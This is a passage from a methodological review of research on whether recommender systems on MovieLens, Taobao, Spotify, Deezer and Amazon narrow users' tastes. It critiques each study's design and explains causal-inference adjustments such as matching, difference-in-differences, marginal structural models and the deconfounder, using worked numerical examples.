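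$$\mu_n-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\gamma\,\Sigma_{nn},$$

where $\mu_n$ is the value the user expects, $\Sigma_{nn}$ is the variance (how unsure she is) and $\gamma$ is her aversion to risk. Trying item 0 reduces the variance from 1 to 0.75 for its neighbours, but only to about 0.94 for item 2. Suppose item 0 was a disappointment, worth −0.5. She now expects −0.25 from the neighbours and −0.125 from item 2. But with $\gamma$ at 2, the neighbours come out at −1.00 and item 2 at −1.06, so she picks something similar to what she has just disliked.

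In Aridor and colleagues' simulations, the recommender gives users the part of each item's value that is common to all of them. Users with this information are more likely to explore distant items, so each user's choices narrow less. Their choices also become more alike, because the recommender points them towards the same items.

The model reproduces the MovieLens pattern even though the true values in it never change. Aridor and colleagues designed it to do this, so the match is not independent evidence that real viewers behave this way. Still, it shows that the viewing recorded in a log can narrow when nobody's taste has narrowed and nobody has seen a recommendation.

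Learning also complicates testing for a change of taste by offering someone the same page twice. Suppose a user is indifferent between items 1 and 2 before trying item 0. Afterwards she picks item 1 from the same page, because she has learned something about what she enjoys. Researchers cannot distinguish this kind of learning from a change in what she enjoys using only a log of her choices. Aridor and colleagues recommend that platforms collect data on what users believe about items they have not tried.

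### Clicks and purchases on Taobao

In *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems*, Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2020) adapted the MovieLens design to Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. They collected the logs of 86,192 users from January to May 2019 and discarded the first two months. These logs are richer than MovieLens data because they record which recommendations each user browsed, as well as clicks and purchases anywhere on the platform. They classed users as followers if they clicked on something in at least 80% of the recommendation pages they viewed, and as ignorers if they did so in at most 20%. Only 13,162 people, or 15% of the sample, fit either definition.

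Ge and colleagues tested whether users' interests had become more fixed, which they call reinforcement. They represented each product as a list of numbers and averaged these lists over a block of 100 clicks, or ten purchases, to give each user a position. They then clustered users with similar positions and compared everyone's first block with their last.

One measure Ge and colleagues used, the Calinski-Harabasz index, is high when clusters are tight and far apart. They kept each user in their original cluster and recalculated the index from users' last blocks. For clicks, the index fell by 48.2 among followers and 50.7 among ignorers; for purchases, it fell by 32.7 and 35.5, respectively. They interpret the smaller falls among followers as reinforcement.

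However, they used 24 click clusters for the followers and 20 for the ignorers, because those numbers fitted each group best, and the falls get smaller as the number of clusters rises. They also published the falls for nearby numbers, which allows a comparison with the same number in both groups:

| Number of click clusters | Fall among followers | Fall among ignorers |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 53.5 | 52.0 |
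| 20 | 52.2 | 50.7 |
| 22 | 50.1 | 48.0 |
| 24 | 48.2 | 45.7 |

For purchases, the index falls further among ignorers than among followers when there are eight or fewer clusters, but further among followers when there are nine or more. A result that depends on giving each group its own number of clusters is weak evidence of reinforcement, though there may be good reasons for that choice.

Ge and colleagues' other measure is more convincing. They clustered the last blocks again and measured how well the new clusters matched the old ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance. For clicks, followers scored 0.099 on average and ignorers 0.077. Having fewer clusters raises this score, and the ignorers had fewer, so the number of clusters cannot explain why they scored lower. For purchases, the average scores did not differ significantly. Ge and colleagues conclude that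 clicks show a tendency towards an echo chamber and that purchases show it less. They suggest that tastes in purchases are steadier because people have to pay. But both click scores are close to 0, so the clusters changed a great deal within three months in both groups.

The causation behind the small difference that remains could easily run the other way. A recommender that learns from past clicks works best for people whose interests stay the same, so these people click on more of its pages and qualify as followers. Stable interests would then lead people to follow the recommender, even if it reinforced nothing. This could also explain why the difference appears in clicks and not in purchases, since Ge and colleagues used clicks to define the groups.

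The click analysis included only users with at least 300 clicks in three months. About 81% of the followers met this condition, but only 35% of the ignorers did, so the remaining ignorers are unusually active shoppers for people who rarely click on recommendations.

The p-values in the study are tiny, some below $10^{-50}$, but they come from repeating each calculation on 50 random subsamples of the same users. They therefore measure how much the result varies between overlapping samples. Using 5,000 subsamples would make the p-values even smaller without adding any users to the data.

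### Recommended and self-chosen music on Spotify

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, had data on over 100 million users, who played songs around 70 billion times in four weeks of July 2019. They concentrated on paying subscribers, because the free service limits what people can choose. They also had a finer measure of variety. Using more than 850 million playlists, Spotify gives each song a list of 40 numbers, or vector, such that songs that often appear together have similar vectors. If a user plays song $j$, with vector $s_j$, a total of $w_j$ times, her average position is

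$$\mu=\frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

and her generalist-specialist score is the average similarity between the songs she plays and that position:

$$GS=\frac{1}{\sum_j w_j}\sum_j w_j\,\frac{s_j\cdot\mu}{\lVert s_j\rVert\,\lVert\mu\rVert}.$$

A high score means narrow listening. For example, suppose all folk songs have the vector (1, 0) and all jazz songs have the vector (0, 1).

| Ruth's ten plays | Score |
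|---|---|
| 10 folk | 1.00 |
| 9 folk, 1 jazz | 0.91 |
| 5 folk, 5 jazz | 0.71 |
| 10 jazz | 1.00 |

If Ruth gradually switches entirely from folk to jazz, her score falls and then returns to where it started. The score measures how wide her listening is, not which music she likes, so a steady score doesn't rule out a complete change of taste.

Anderson and colleagues calculated separate scores for each user's organic and "programmed" listening. Organic listening came from searches, the user's own collections and playlists made by other users. Programmed listening came from personalised playlists, radio and playlists made by Spotify's editors, so it includes more than algorithmic recommendation. For the vast majority of users, programmed listening was narrower than organic listening.

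As they point out, this might be because recommendations push people towards similar songs, or because people turn to recommendations when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they want to explore. A randomised experiment with podcast recommendations on Spotify can better separate these explanations.

Narrow recommendations need not narrow a person's listening as a whole. Suppose Ruth plays only folk from her own library and only jazz from the home page, in equal amounts. Her organic and programmed scores are both 1.00, the narrowest possible, but the score for all her listening is 0.71. Without the home page, she might have played only folk. Comparing the two parts of her listening does not show what she would have played without recommendations.

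Users' diversity scores in July 2018 correlated at 0.72 with their scores the following month and at 0.56 with their scores a year later. Anderson and colleagues conclude from this stability that diversity is an inherent trait of the listener. But the correlations only show that users' ranking by diversity stayed roughly the same, and they would be no different if everyone's listening had narrowed by the same amount.

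Anderson and colleagues split users into those whose listening had become more diverse over the year and those whose listening had become less diverse, then compared the sources of each group's plays in July 2019. The first group relied more on their own playlists and less on every kind of programmed listening. Anderson and colleagues describe this as users becoming more diverse by shifting away from algorithms, but plays from a single month cannot show that anyone's habits had shifted since the year before. A growing interest in music may also lead people both to branch out and to start making playlists.

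This comparison excludes people who left within the year. Among the least active subscribers, those with the narrowest listening left at a rate 30 percentage points above the overall average, compared with 5 points above it for those with the widest. A sample of those who stayed therefore underrepresents narrow listeners.

### Different listeners on Deezer

Averages over all users can hide differences in how people use recommendations. Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues (*Follow the guides*, 2021) tracked 8,639 French subscribers to Deezer, another music service, through 2019. They separated algorithmic recommendations from playlists that Deezer's staff chose, and divided listeners into four classes by how they reached their music.

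| Class | Share of users | Organic plays | Algorithmic plays | Editorial plays | Different songs per play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very organic | 62% | 94% | 2% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Organic | 19% | 70% | 23% | 7% | 0.38 |
| Algorithmic | 11% | 36% | 58% | 6% | 0.39 |
| Editorial | 8% | 55% | 7% | 38% | 0.41 |

The shares of plays are for a typical member of each class. The last column is the number of different songs divided by the number of plays, averaged over the hours of the day, so a low figure means a lot of repetition. People who chose nearly everything themselves repeated songs the most, and the other three classes had similar figures to each other.

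Each class of users repeated songs most within its main way of listening. Algorithmic users, for example, heard more repeats in their algorithmic plays than in their editorial ones. This is probably partly arithmetic, because the share of repeats tends to rise with the number of plays, whatever the source.

Algorithmic recommendations were associated with less popular artists, and editorial recommendations with more popular ones. The 73 most popular artists accounted for a quarter of all plays. Algorithms supplied 9% of these artists' plays, compared with 14% of plays overall, while editors supplied 8%, compared with 7% overall. The same tendencies appeared in every class of listener. Villermet and colleagues conclude that how recommendations relate to diversity depends on the user.

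They describe the classes as convenient bins with no natural boundaries. The classes also come from the same year of listening as the outcomes, so the design shares the MovieLens study's weakness. A listener who mostly wants to replay her favourite album will open her library and count as both organic and repetitive. Her repetition is then a reason she doesn't use recommendations rather than a result of not using them.

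The organic plays may also reflect the recommender's influence, since they include songs that someone first heard in an algorithmic mix and then saved to a playlist.

### Do recommendations carry over into people's own choices?

Such a carry-over is closer to a change of preference than a narrow page is. Epps-Darling, Bouyer and Cramer (2020), in *Artist Gender Representation in Music Streaming*, looked for a relationship of this kind among 200,000 paying Spotify users in the United States. They used the share of female artists in a user's algorithmic and editorial streams to predict the share in that user's organic streams, controlling for age, gender and most-played genre.

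Listeners who heard more women through recommendations also tended to choose more women themselves. The final model explained about 37% of the variation between users in the organic share. The relationship between algorithmic and organic listening was stronger for men than for women, and for listeners aged 18 to 29 than for those over 45. Epps-Darling and colleagues suggest that younger listeners may be more open to recommendations, or that radio and other outside influences matter more to older ones.

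The study does not establish that the recommendations came before the organic listening. The abstract calls that listening "future", but the list of variables defines all three shares over a 28-day period, and the sample comes from a single such period, ending on 30 September 2018. A recommender that learns from searches will recommend more women artists to someone who already searches for them, and this alone would produce the relationship.

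Controlling for favourite genre removes only a little of this, because pop was the top genre for 51% of users and pop fans can like very different singers. Recommended plays also count towards a user's top genre, so if recommendations led someone from rap to pop, the control would remove part of their effect. Epps-Darling and colleagues say their results are not causal. A stronger log study would relate a change in recommendations in one month to organic plays in the next, among people whose organic plays had been similar beforehand.

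### Has it become harder to leave a genre on Amazon?

In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) used Amazon book ratings to study whether the company's recommender has made it harder for readers to change their preferences. The ratings cover twenty years, long enough for tastes to change. He measured the difficulty with Barrier-to-Exit, which Rakova and Chowdhury had proposed as an estimate of how much effort a user must make before a system recognises that their preferences have changed.

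The calculation starts with a score for each reader's interest in a category $i$, such as thrillers, in each period $t$:

$$c_t^i=\sum_j m_{tj}^i\, r_{tj}.$$

Here $r_{tj}$ is the number of stars she gave to book $j$, and $m_{tj}^i$, between 0 and 1, is how well the book fits the category. Amazon does not publish the fit, so Rystrøm estimated it from how often categories appear together on the same books. Next, he set a normal range for each reader, two standard deviations either side of her recent average. A reader changes her preference when her score goes above this range and later drops below it. Her Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of the scores in between that fall within the range:

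$$\text{Barrier-to-Exit}^i=\sum_{\tau\ \text{in between}} c_\tau^i.$$

Suppose a reader's scores for thrillers are 14, 6, 5, 4 and 0, where 14 is above her range and 0 is below it. Her barrier is 6 + 5 + 4 = 15.

Rystrøm calculated barriers for 50,626 users between 1998 and 2018. He then fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between users and between categories, and for the number of ratings each user made during the change. The barrier rose by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over the twenty years.

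These users are a small and unusual group of Amazon users. From raw data on around 15 million people, Rystrøm kept the roughly 350,000 with more than 20 ratings, and only one in seven of them had changed preference by this definition. No barrier can be measured for a reader who never leaves thrillers, even if the recommender is the reason she stays. The same is true of someone who drops the genre overnight, because there are no scores in between. If recommendations became so effective that the readers with the highest barriers stopped leaving, those readers would drop out of the data and the average barrier would fall.

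The sample also changed over time. Few barriers come from the early years, and the average user contributes fewer than two, so the trend mostly compares different people in different years. The model allows for differences between users, but with so little data on each, it cannot fully separate a change in Amazon from a change in who reviews books there.

There are further doubts about what the barrier measures. The formula doesn't include any information about recommendations. The interest score is a sum of ratings, so it drops when someone rates fewer books, perhaps because she is busy, and the drop can count as a change of preference. The barrier also depends on how generously people rate. If all ratings rose by 6%, roughly as Netflix's did in early 2004, every barrier would rise by 6% too.

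Adjusting for the number of ratings makes the trend still harder to interpret. With that number held constant, the barrier can rise mainly because each rating adds more to the sum, through more stars or a closer fit between the book and the category. The 1.8% annual rise therefore does not mean that readers had to rate more books before a change registered. Rystrøm says the study does not provide a "smoking gun" for manipulation, and notes that Amazon's recommender probably relies mostly on browsing and purchases, which the data do not include. The study also has no comparison group of readers who received no recommendations, so even a valid measure of rising difficulty would not show that the recommender caused it.

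### Why the signs disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as variety. The Deezer measure counts different songs, and the Spotify measure looks at how similar the songs are. With the simple folk and jazz vectors used above, they rank two listeners in opposite orders:

| 100 plays | Different songs per play | Generalist-specialist score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 folk songs, once each | 1.00 (varied) | 1.00 (narrow) |
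| One folk song and one jazz song, 50 times each | 0.02 (repetitive) | 0.71 (broad) |

Villermet and colleagues found that heavy users of recommendations on Deezer repeat songs less, while Anderson and colleagues found that recommended songs on Spotify resemble one another. These findings are compatible because the studies measure diversity differently. If a recommender kept finding new folk songs for a folk fan, her listening would become more diverse by the Deezer measure but stay just as narrow by the Spotify measure.

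The studies also use different baselines. The MovieLens study compared how much two groups of people changed over time, while the main Spotify result compared two parts of the same person's listening within a month. Recommended songs could be more alike than the songs a listener finds herself, even if her listening narrows less than it would have without recommendations. The Amazon study compared one year with another and had no group without recommendations.

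The studies also grouped users differently. The Taobao study counted users as followers if they clicked on something in at least 80% of recommendation pages, while the MovieLens study required them to take recommendations in only half of their blocks. Deezer's "algorithmic" listeners still chose about a third of their music themselves. Matching or weighting users on their initial characteristics could make such groups more comparable, at least on the traits recorded in the log.

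The MovieLens and Taobao results may be consistent. On MovieLens, the variety of choices fell less over time for followers than for ignorers, which Nguyen presents as good news about recommenders. On Taobao, click clusters changed less for followers than for ignorers, which Ge and colleagues present as a sign of an echo chamber. In both cases, the people who took recommendations changed less. Recommenders might be holding people's tastes in place, but the same pattern would appear if people with steady tastes get better recommendations and so take more of them.

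## Can statistical adjustment remove self-selection and organic drift?

In the log studies of narrowing, the people who took recommendations and those who did not probably differed before the comparison began. Statisticians have several ways to correct for such differences without an experiment. The simplest assume that the log records everything that affects both exposure and taste. Others allow for hidden differences between users, provided that these stay fixed over time or leave a recognisable pattern in what people watch.

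### Matching and stratification

*A Causal View for Item-level Effect of Recommendation on User Preference* (Cai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) estimates how recommending one item, $v$, changes the chance that a user later likes a different item, $j$, counting a click as a like. Its causal graph has two confounders. One is time, which affects both what a service recommends and what people click, since news stories go stale. The other is the user's features, such as how often she clicks and on what.

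They looked at every occasion on which the service showed someone item $j$, and called the occasion treated if the service had already recommended $v$ to that person. To remove the effect of time, they stratified the occasions by date, comparing treated with untreated occasions only within a block of neighbouring dates. They dropped users who first saw $v$ during the block.

To remove the effect of features, they matched each treated occasion with an untreated one from the same block whose user had a similar click history. If $h_i$ is a user's past click rate on everything and $h^v_i$ her past click rate on items in $v$'s category, the distance between two users is

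$$d=\tfrac12\left|\,(h_i+h^v_i)-(h_{i'}+h^v_{i'})\,\right|.$$

The estimated effect of $v$ on $j$ is the average difference in clicks between matched occasions, with larger blocks counting for more. The procedure sorts users by the single number $h_i+h^v_i$, which made it 15 to 20 times faster than one based on propensities. But it can match users with very different habits, such as one who clicks on 2% of everything and 8% of sport and one who clicks on 8% of everything and 2% of sport.

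Cai and colleagues used logs from Microsoft News, with about 750,000 users and 98 million exposures, and from ContentWise, which covers films and television series, with about 30,000 users and 3.6 million exposures. Nobody knows the true effects in these data, so the researchers judged the method by whether it made treated and untreated occasions alike. The table gives the share of their statistical tests that found a difference at the 5% level.

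| | Microsoft News, before | Microsoft News, after | ContentWise, before | ContentWise, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 49% | 9% | 69% | 24% |
| Click rate on everything | 51% | 19% | 60% | 14% |
| Click rate in $v$'s category | 39% | 3% | 58% | 6% |

If the groups differed only by chance, about 5% of tests would find a difference. Most of the figures after adjustment are still above 5%, and the figure for time on ContentWise is far above it. Some of the improvement comes from testing smaller groups, where real differences are harder to detect. On Microsoft News, splitting the occasions at random reduced the figure for time from 49% to 36%, even though a random split cannot remove confounding.

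They then looked at pairs of news stories that attracted some of the same readers. When both stories were in the same category, recommending one raised clicks on the other in 66% of pairs. The average increase across all same-category pairs was 1.2 percentage points, which is large for a site where readers click on about 4% of what they see. When the stories were in different categories, the effect was positive in only 48% of pairs. Cai and colleagues conclude that recommendations on Microsoft News unavoidably lead to filter bubbles.

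### Does balance on measured features balance taste?

One of Cai and colleagues' comparisons shows that balancing one feature can leave another unbalanced. When they matched Microsoft News users only on their click rate in $v$'s category, that rate differed in only 0.02% of tests. But the overall click rate, which they left out of the matching, differed in 56% of tests, compared with 51% without any matching. On ContentWise, the same matching reduced differences in the overall click rate from 60% of tests to 22%. Whether matching on one feature balances another depends on how closely the two are related, and an analyst can't check this for a taste she hasn't measured.

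Matching users on their click rate for a category misses differences in taste within that category. Suppose that a news site has equal numbers of tennis fans and football fans, and that all of them click on 10% of sports stories. Tennis fans click on 20% of tennis stories and no football stories, and football fans do the reverse. The service shows tennis story $v$ to 80% of the tennis fans and 20% of the football fans, then later shows everybody tennis story $j$. Of those who saw $v$, 16% click on $j$, compared with 4% of those who did not. Matching on the click rate for sport doesn't change this difference, because everyone has the same rate. The estimated effect of $v$ is therefore 12 percentage points, even though $v$ had no effect on anyone.

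Hidden tastes like these raise the estimate most when $v$ and $j$ are in the same category and appeal to the same people, which is where Cai and colleagues found their largest effects. Their results are therefore consistent with either a real filter bubble or self-selection that the adjustment didn't remove. A sensitivity analysis could show how strong the hidden taste would have to be to explain the results without a filter bubble.

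A recommender can have a real effect on what people click without changing their preferences. Someone who reads about the start of a trial may click on the verdict because she wants to know how it ended.

### Fixed effects and difference-in-differences

An analyst who sees the same users many times can remove some tastes without measuring them. A fixed-effects model gives each user and each period its own constant:

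$$Y_{it}=\alpha_i+\lambda_t+\beta D_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}.$$

$Y_{it}$ might be the share of user $i$'s listening in month $t$ that is jazz, and $D_{it}$ is 1 if she received the recommendations being studied. Her constant $\alpha_i$ absorbs any lasting taste, whether or not the log reveals it, and $\lambda_t$ absorbs drift that affects everyone equally. The effect $\beta$ comes from comparing each user with herself at other times.

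With two groups and two periods, this becomes difference-in-differences. Suppose a music service introduces an optional jazz mix in February. The table shows jazz as a share of listening.

| | January | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who turned the mix on | 20% | 32% | +12 |
| Users who left it off | 10% | 14% | +4 |

The estimated effect is 12 − 4 = 8 points. The two groups can start with different tastes, but the estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the mix, the users who turned it on would also have gained 4 points. The MovieLens comparison of followers and ignorers relied on the same kind of assumption.

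Suppose the two groups' shares were 8% and 6% the previous October. Then the first group gained 12 points between October and January and the second gained 4, before the mix existed. If both groups continued at the same pace, the mix had no effect, and the 8-point difference arose entirely because users who were already moving towards jazz chose to turn on the mix.

A long enough log lets the analyst check for this, but similar trends in the past do not guarantee similar trends afterwards. If Ruth met the saxophonist in February and turned on the mix the same week, her listening up to January would look like everyone else's. The assumption also depends on whether change is measured in percentage points or as a proportion. The users who left the mix off went from 10% to 14%, a rise of 4 points, or two fifths. If the other group would also have risen by two fifths without the mix, they would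 have reached 28%, and the effect of the mix would be 4 points instead of 8.

Economists can relax the assumption by letting users respond to shared trends to different degrees. *A Latent Factor Panel Approach to Spatiotemporal Causal Inference* (2025) describes one such method, interactive fixed effects, which adds terms that multiply a user's sensitivity by a trend common to many users. This could account for a film that got some people into jazz more than others, but it can't account for Ruth's saxophonist, who affects only her.

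Fixed effects are also poorly suited to measuring lasting changes of taste. *Panel Experiments and Dynamic Causal Effects* (2020) shows that the method does not recover the average immediate effect of an exposure when past exposures have lasting effects and exposure tends to persist. An example with a single exposure shows how lasting effects distort the estimate. Suppose jazz is 20% of Ruth's listening in January, a jazz-heavy page in February raises it to 30%, and it stays there after the page goes back to normal. Comparing February with the average of January and March gives an effect of 5 points, half the true one. If the data run to December, the comparison gives 0.9 points. The longer her new taste lasts, the smaller the estimated effect, because more of the comparison months already include it. Using only earlier months for the comparison avoids this, but then the analyst has to estimate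 drift from other users.

Estimates from ordinary logs can still be useful. In autumn 2015 Facebook ran a randomised test of a feature that put posts from recommended pages into people's news feeds. *Combining observational and experimental data to find heterogeneous treatment effects* (2016) reports that estimates from observational time series predicted the effects found in the experiment. Estimates can predict these effects without matching their size, since estimates that were double the true effect for everyone would still predict who responds most.

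### Marginal structural models and the g-formula

Some confounders are results of earlier exposure. *Chronic Low-Calorie Sweetener Use and Risk of Abdominal Obesity among Older Adults* deals with a case in which people's weight may affect whether they use sweeteners, and sweeteners may affect their weight. Ignoring past weight leaves it as a confounder, but adjusting for it in an ordinary regression removes any effect that sweeteners have through past weight.

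The same problem arose in the urn world, where the page on day 3 matched the user's choice on day 2 nine times in ten. The true effect of seeing A pages rather than B pages on days 1 and 3 is to raise a user's chance of playing A on day 4 by 47 percentage points. Directly comparing users who saw two A pages with those who saw two B pages gives 58 points, and a regression that holds the day 2 choice constant gives 40.

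Weighting gives the right answer in this example. Of 600 users who see an A page on day 1, 400 choose A on day 2 and 200 choose B. The service then shows an A page to 360 of the 400 who chose A, but to only 20 of the 200 who chose B.

| Users with A pages on both days | Number | Weight | Weighted number | Play A on day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose A on day 2 | 360 | 1/0.9 | 400 | 80% |
| Chose B on day 2 | 20 | 1/0.1 | 200 | 60% |

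Without weights, 78.9% of these users play A on day 4. Weighting restores the two-to-one ratio that the day 2 choices had before the service reacted to them, and the figure falls to 73.3%. The same calculation for users with two B pages gives 26.7%. The difference between the two weighted figures matches the true difference of 47 points.

In general, each user's weight is one over the probability of her whole sequence of exposures, given what had happened before each one:

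$$w_i=\prod_t \frac{1}{P(A_{it}\mid \text{history before } t)}.$$

The analyst then fits a marginal structural model, developed by the epidemiologist James Robins, to the weighted data. It describes the average outcome if everyone had received a given sequence of exposures $a_1,\dots,a_T$. A simple version is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^{a_1,\dots,a_T}]=\alpha+\sum_t\beta_t a_t.$$

In the example, an A page on day 1 adds 26.7 points and an A page on day 3 adds 20.

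Robins's g-formula gets to the same place by prediction. The analyst estimates how users respond to the first page, then what they do after each possible response, and averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^{A,A}]=\sum_x P(x\mid A)\;\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A,x,A]=\tfrac23\times 80\%+\tfrac13\times 60\%=73.3\%,$$

where $x$ is the choice on day 2. For longer histories she repeats the step at every page. The g-formula requires a model of how people behave, while weighting requires a model of how the service picks pages. A platform that stores its logging propensities already has the second model.

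Both methods assume that, among users with the same recorded history, exposure at each step is unrelated to what they would go on to choose. *Does being physically active prevent future disability in older people?* uses these models but calls it unrealistic to assume complete information on all confounders. Stored propensities make this assumption realistic only for the page shown on each visit.

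The methods also require overlap, and the weights become unstable long before overlap fails. In the table, 20 users represent 200. If a user received a page she had only a 10% chance of getting, and this happened five times, her weight would be 100,000 and her tastes could determine the result.

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) applies such weights to recommenders. It weights by the probability of each exposure given the preferences a model inferred at the previous step. Its overlap condition is demanding, since the service must be able to recommend any set of items to any set of users at any time.

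Analysts can also combine weighting with fixed effects. *Adjusting for Unmeasured Confounding in Marginal Structural Models with Propensity-Score Fixed Effects* (2021) gives each person a separate constant in the model of exposure, which can account for unmeasured influences that never change. This would help if Ruth had always loved jazz and her page had always reflected it, but a love of jazz that began in February would still confound the estimate.

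### Can the pattern of exposures reveal hidden tastes?

The deconfounder is meant to infer confounders that nobody recorded. If people who watch westerns also tend to watch war films, some shared trait probably leads them to both. With thousands of films, such patterns might reveal most of what drives people's viewing.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *The Deconfounded Recommender*, applied this idea to ratings. They treat every film a user rated as one she was exposed to, so their exposures are really records of choices. They first fit a model of which films each user watches,

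$$a_{ui}\sim\text{Poisson}(\pi_u^{T}\lambda_i),$$

where $\pi_u$ describes the user and $\lambda_i$ the film. The fitted value $\hat a_{ui}$, roughly how likely she was to watch film $i$, serves as a substitute for the hidden confounders. They then include it in the model of her rating:

$$y_{ui}=\theta_u^{T}\beta_i+\gamma_u\hat a_{ui}+\text{noise}.$$

Their example is a fan of westerns who has also enjoyed two Korean dramas, in an area where foreign films are hard to find. An ordinary recommender gives the dramas little weight because there are only two. The deconfounded recommender gives them more because she was unlikely to come across them.

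They tested the method on songs from Yahoo, where 5,400 users had also rated ten songs picked at random. Its mean squared error on those random songs was 1.77, compared with 1.96 for a standard model and 1.89 for one that weights by propensities. The results were less consistent on a small dataset of coats, where one version only tied with its standard counterpart and another had slightly larger errors for new users.

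These tests measure how well the method predicts ratings. The model gives each user one fixed set of preferences $\theta_u$, so it can't represent preference change. To study change, an analyst would have to use one month's recommendations as the exposures and a later month's choices as the outcome.

Researchers dispute whether the method removes confounding. *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (D'Amour, 2019) gives a simple linear example in which the same data fit effects of the opposite sign and effects nearly twice the true size. It also proves that, without assumptions about the form of the outcome model, the data can identify the effects only if there was no confounding to begin with. D'Amour's *Comment* (2019) traces the difficulty to using the same exposures both to infer people's tastes and as the treatments under study. If Ruth's listening history reveals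 her taste only roughly, some confounding remains, and the data don't show how much. If it reveals her taste perfectly, there is no overlap, because nobody with her taste has a folk lover's history.

Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, raise a different objection to this reasoning. In their main example, half of all users have heard one record and half have heard another, independently. Users who have heard exactly one of the two love jazz, and the rest do not. Because the exposures are independent, a model of them finds no pattern to adjust for. Yet the two exposures together identify exactly who loves jazz, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that hearing exactly one record makes people love it.

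In reply, *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (Wang and Blei, 2020) restates the method's assumptions. Some variable must make all the exposures independent of one another and, together with the recorded features, remove all confounding. The exposures must also determine this variable exactly. The counterexamples break these conditions. Wang and Blei add that the method is "not a turnkey solution" and that researchers should still try to measure confounders. In an update, Ogburn and colleagues accept that the restated assumptions are enough to control for confounding, but argue that some of the original theorems now refer to people who cannot exist under those assumptions, because their exposure histories imply one taste and they have another.

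The recommender is a more favourable case than most because Wang and colleagues ask about one film at a time and can infer taste from all the others. D'Amour agrees that this can work when the confounder can be recovered from the other films alone and overlap holds for the film being studied.

*Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models* (Grimmer, Knox and Stewart, 2020) points out that the deconfounder also assumes no treatment causes another. A feedback loop violates this assumption. For example, on a music service, a jazz recommendation in March leads to a play, which leads to more jazz recommendations in April. The deconfounder would attribute the resulting cluster of jazz to lasting taste and adjust for it, which could remove the change the analyst was looking for.

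Grimmer and colleagues also reran the deconfounder's published tests where they could get the data, and found that it did not consistently beat a plain regression on the treatments. In a study of how actors affect film revenue, it estimated that appearances by the comic-book writer Stan Lee multiplied revenue ninefold, which would be worth $15.5 billion. His cameos in Marvel films total 200 seconds. Adjusting for each film's budget gave much more reasonable estimates. Budget affects the casting of many actors, so it is the kind of confounder that the deconfounder should account for. On this evidence, an analyst would do better to record what the recommender knew about each user than to reconstruct it afterwards.

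### Negative controls

An analyst can test any of these methods on an outcome that the recommendation could not have affected, called a negative control. If the method finds an effect on that outcome, some bias remains.

Past data are a good source of negative controls. In the tennis example, the analyst could run the same matched comparison on tennis stories that appeared in the month before $v$. It would again give 12 points, which shows that the original 12 points were not an effect of $v$. The October figures for the jazz mix are the same kind of control. Subtracting the control estimate from the main one would reduce an apparent effect of 15 points to 3, but this assumes that the bias was the same size before and after $v$, which is the parallel trends assumption again.

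The suspected confounder must also affect the control. Clicks on weather forecasts have nothing to do with liking tennis, so finding no effect on them would be only weak evidence that tennis fans and football fans were properly matched.

Suitable controls are harder to find among later behaviour. Ruth's searches for jazz may look unrelated to what the home page recommended, but if the page increased her taste for jazz, she would search for it more often. An apparent effect on her searches could therefore come from leftover confounding or from the preference change.

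Recommendations that nobody saw are also a useful control. If Ruth closed the app after the fifth slot, a jazz track in the eighteenth cannot have changed her taste. If unseen jazz tracks still predict more jazz listening a month later, after all the adjustments, then whatever put jazz on her page, perhaps the searches that the saxophonist inspired, is still confounding the estimate. This check requires a log of what reached the screen as well as what the service sent.

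D'Amour notes that Sharma and colleagues used a related test to find comparisons free of confounding in a log, then used them to estimate a recommender's effect on purchases. He warns that passing such a test means only that no problem was detected, which is reassuring only if the test would probably have detected one. If the estimate for the unseen tracks is zero but could plausibly be off by five points either way, confounding could still have produced a three-point effect for the tracks Ruth did see.

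## How much hidden confounding would overturn a result?

When a service has not stored its logging propensities, analysts often estimate them from the log. Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, show that such estimates can be badly biased and still pass the usual checks. In their example, a service chooses between an item with general appeal and a niche item that a minority of users love and nobody else wants. The service can tell which users belong to the minority, but the analyst can't. The table applies the example's click rates to 1,000 visits, with the service picking the item that suits the visitor nine times in ten.

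| | Niche item shown | Clicks | General item shown | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority (400 visits) | 360 | 360 | 40 | 28 |
| Everyone else (600 visits) | 60 | 0 | 540 | 378 |
| Total | 420 | 360 | 580 | 406 |

In the log, people click on the niche item 86% of the time they see it and on the general item 70% of the time. If everyone saw the niche item, only 40% would click, while the general item would still get 70%. An analyst who uses each item's share of displays (42% and 58%) as its propensity will therefore wrongly recommend the niche item. With these numbers, she will make this mistake unless the service shows people the less suitable item more than 22% of the time. More data would not help, since Jeunen and London found the same problem with two million simulated visits.

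One common check compares the propensities with how often each item appeared, and here they match by construction. Another tests whether the weights average 1, as correct weights do. To estimate what would happen if everyone saw the niche item, the analyst gives the 420 visits that showed it a weight of 1/0.42 and the others zero, and these weights also average exactly 1. Jeunen and London prove that this happens for any policy the analyst might evaluate. Analysts also look for items the service never shows, but both items here appear often.

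Jeunen and London derive a formula for the bias, but it contains the true propensities, which the analyst does not have. She can instead calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change her conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. In *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018) trace it back at least to work in 1959 on smoking and lung cancer.

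### The E-value

Epidemiologists often report an E-value, a single number for how strong hidden confounding would have to be to overturn a result. It is calculated from a risk ratio, the probability of an outcome in one group divided by its probability in another. If 30% of a music service's heavy users of recommendations narrowed their listening over a year, compared with 20% of its light users, the risk ratio would be 1.5.

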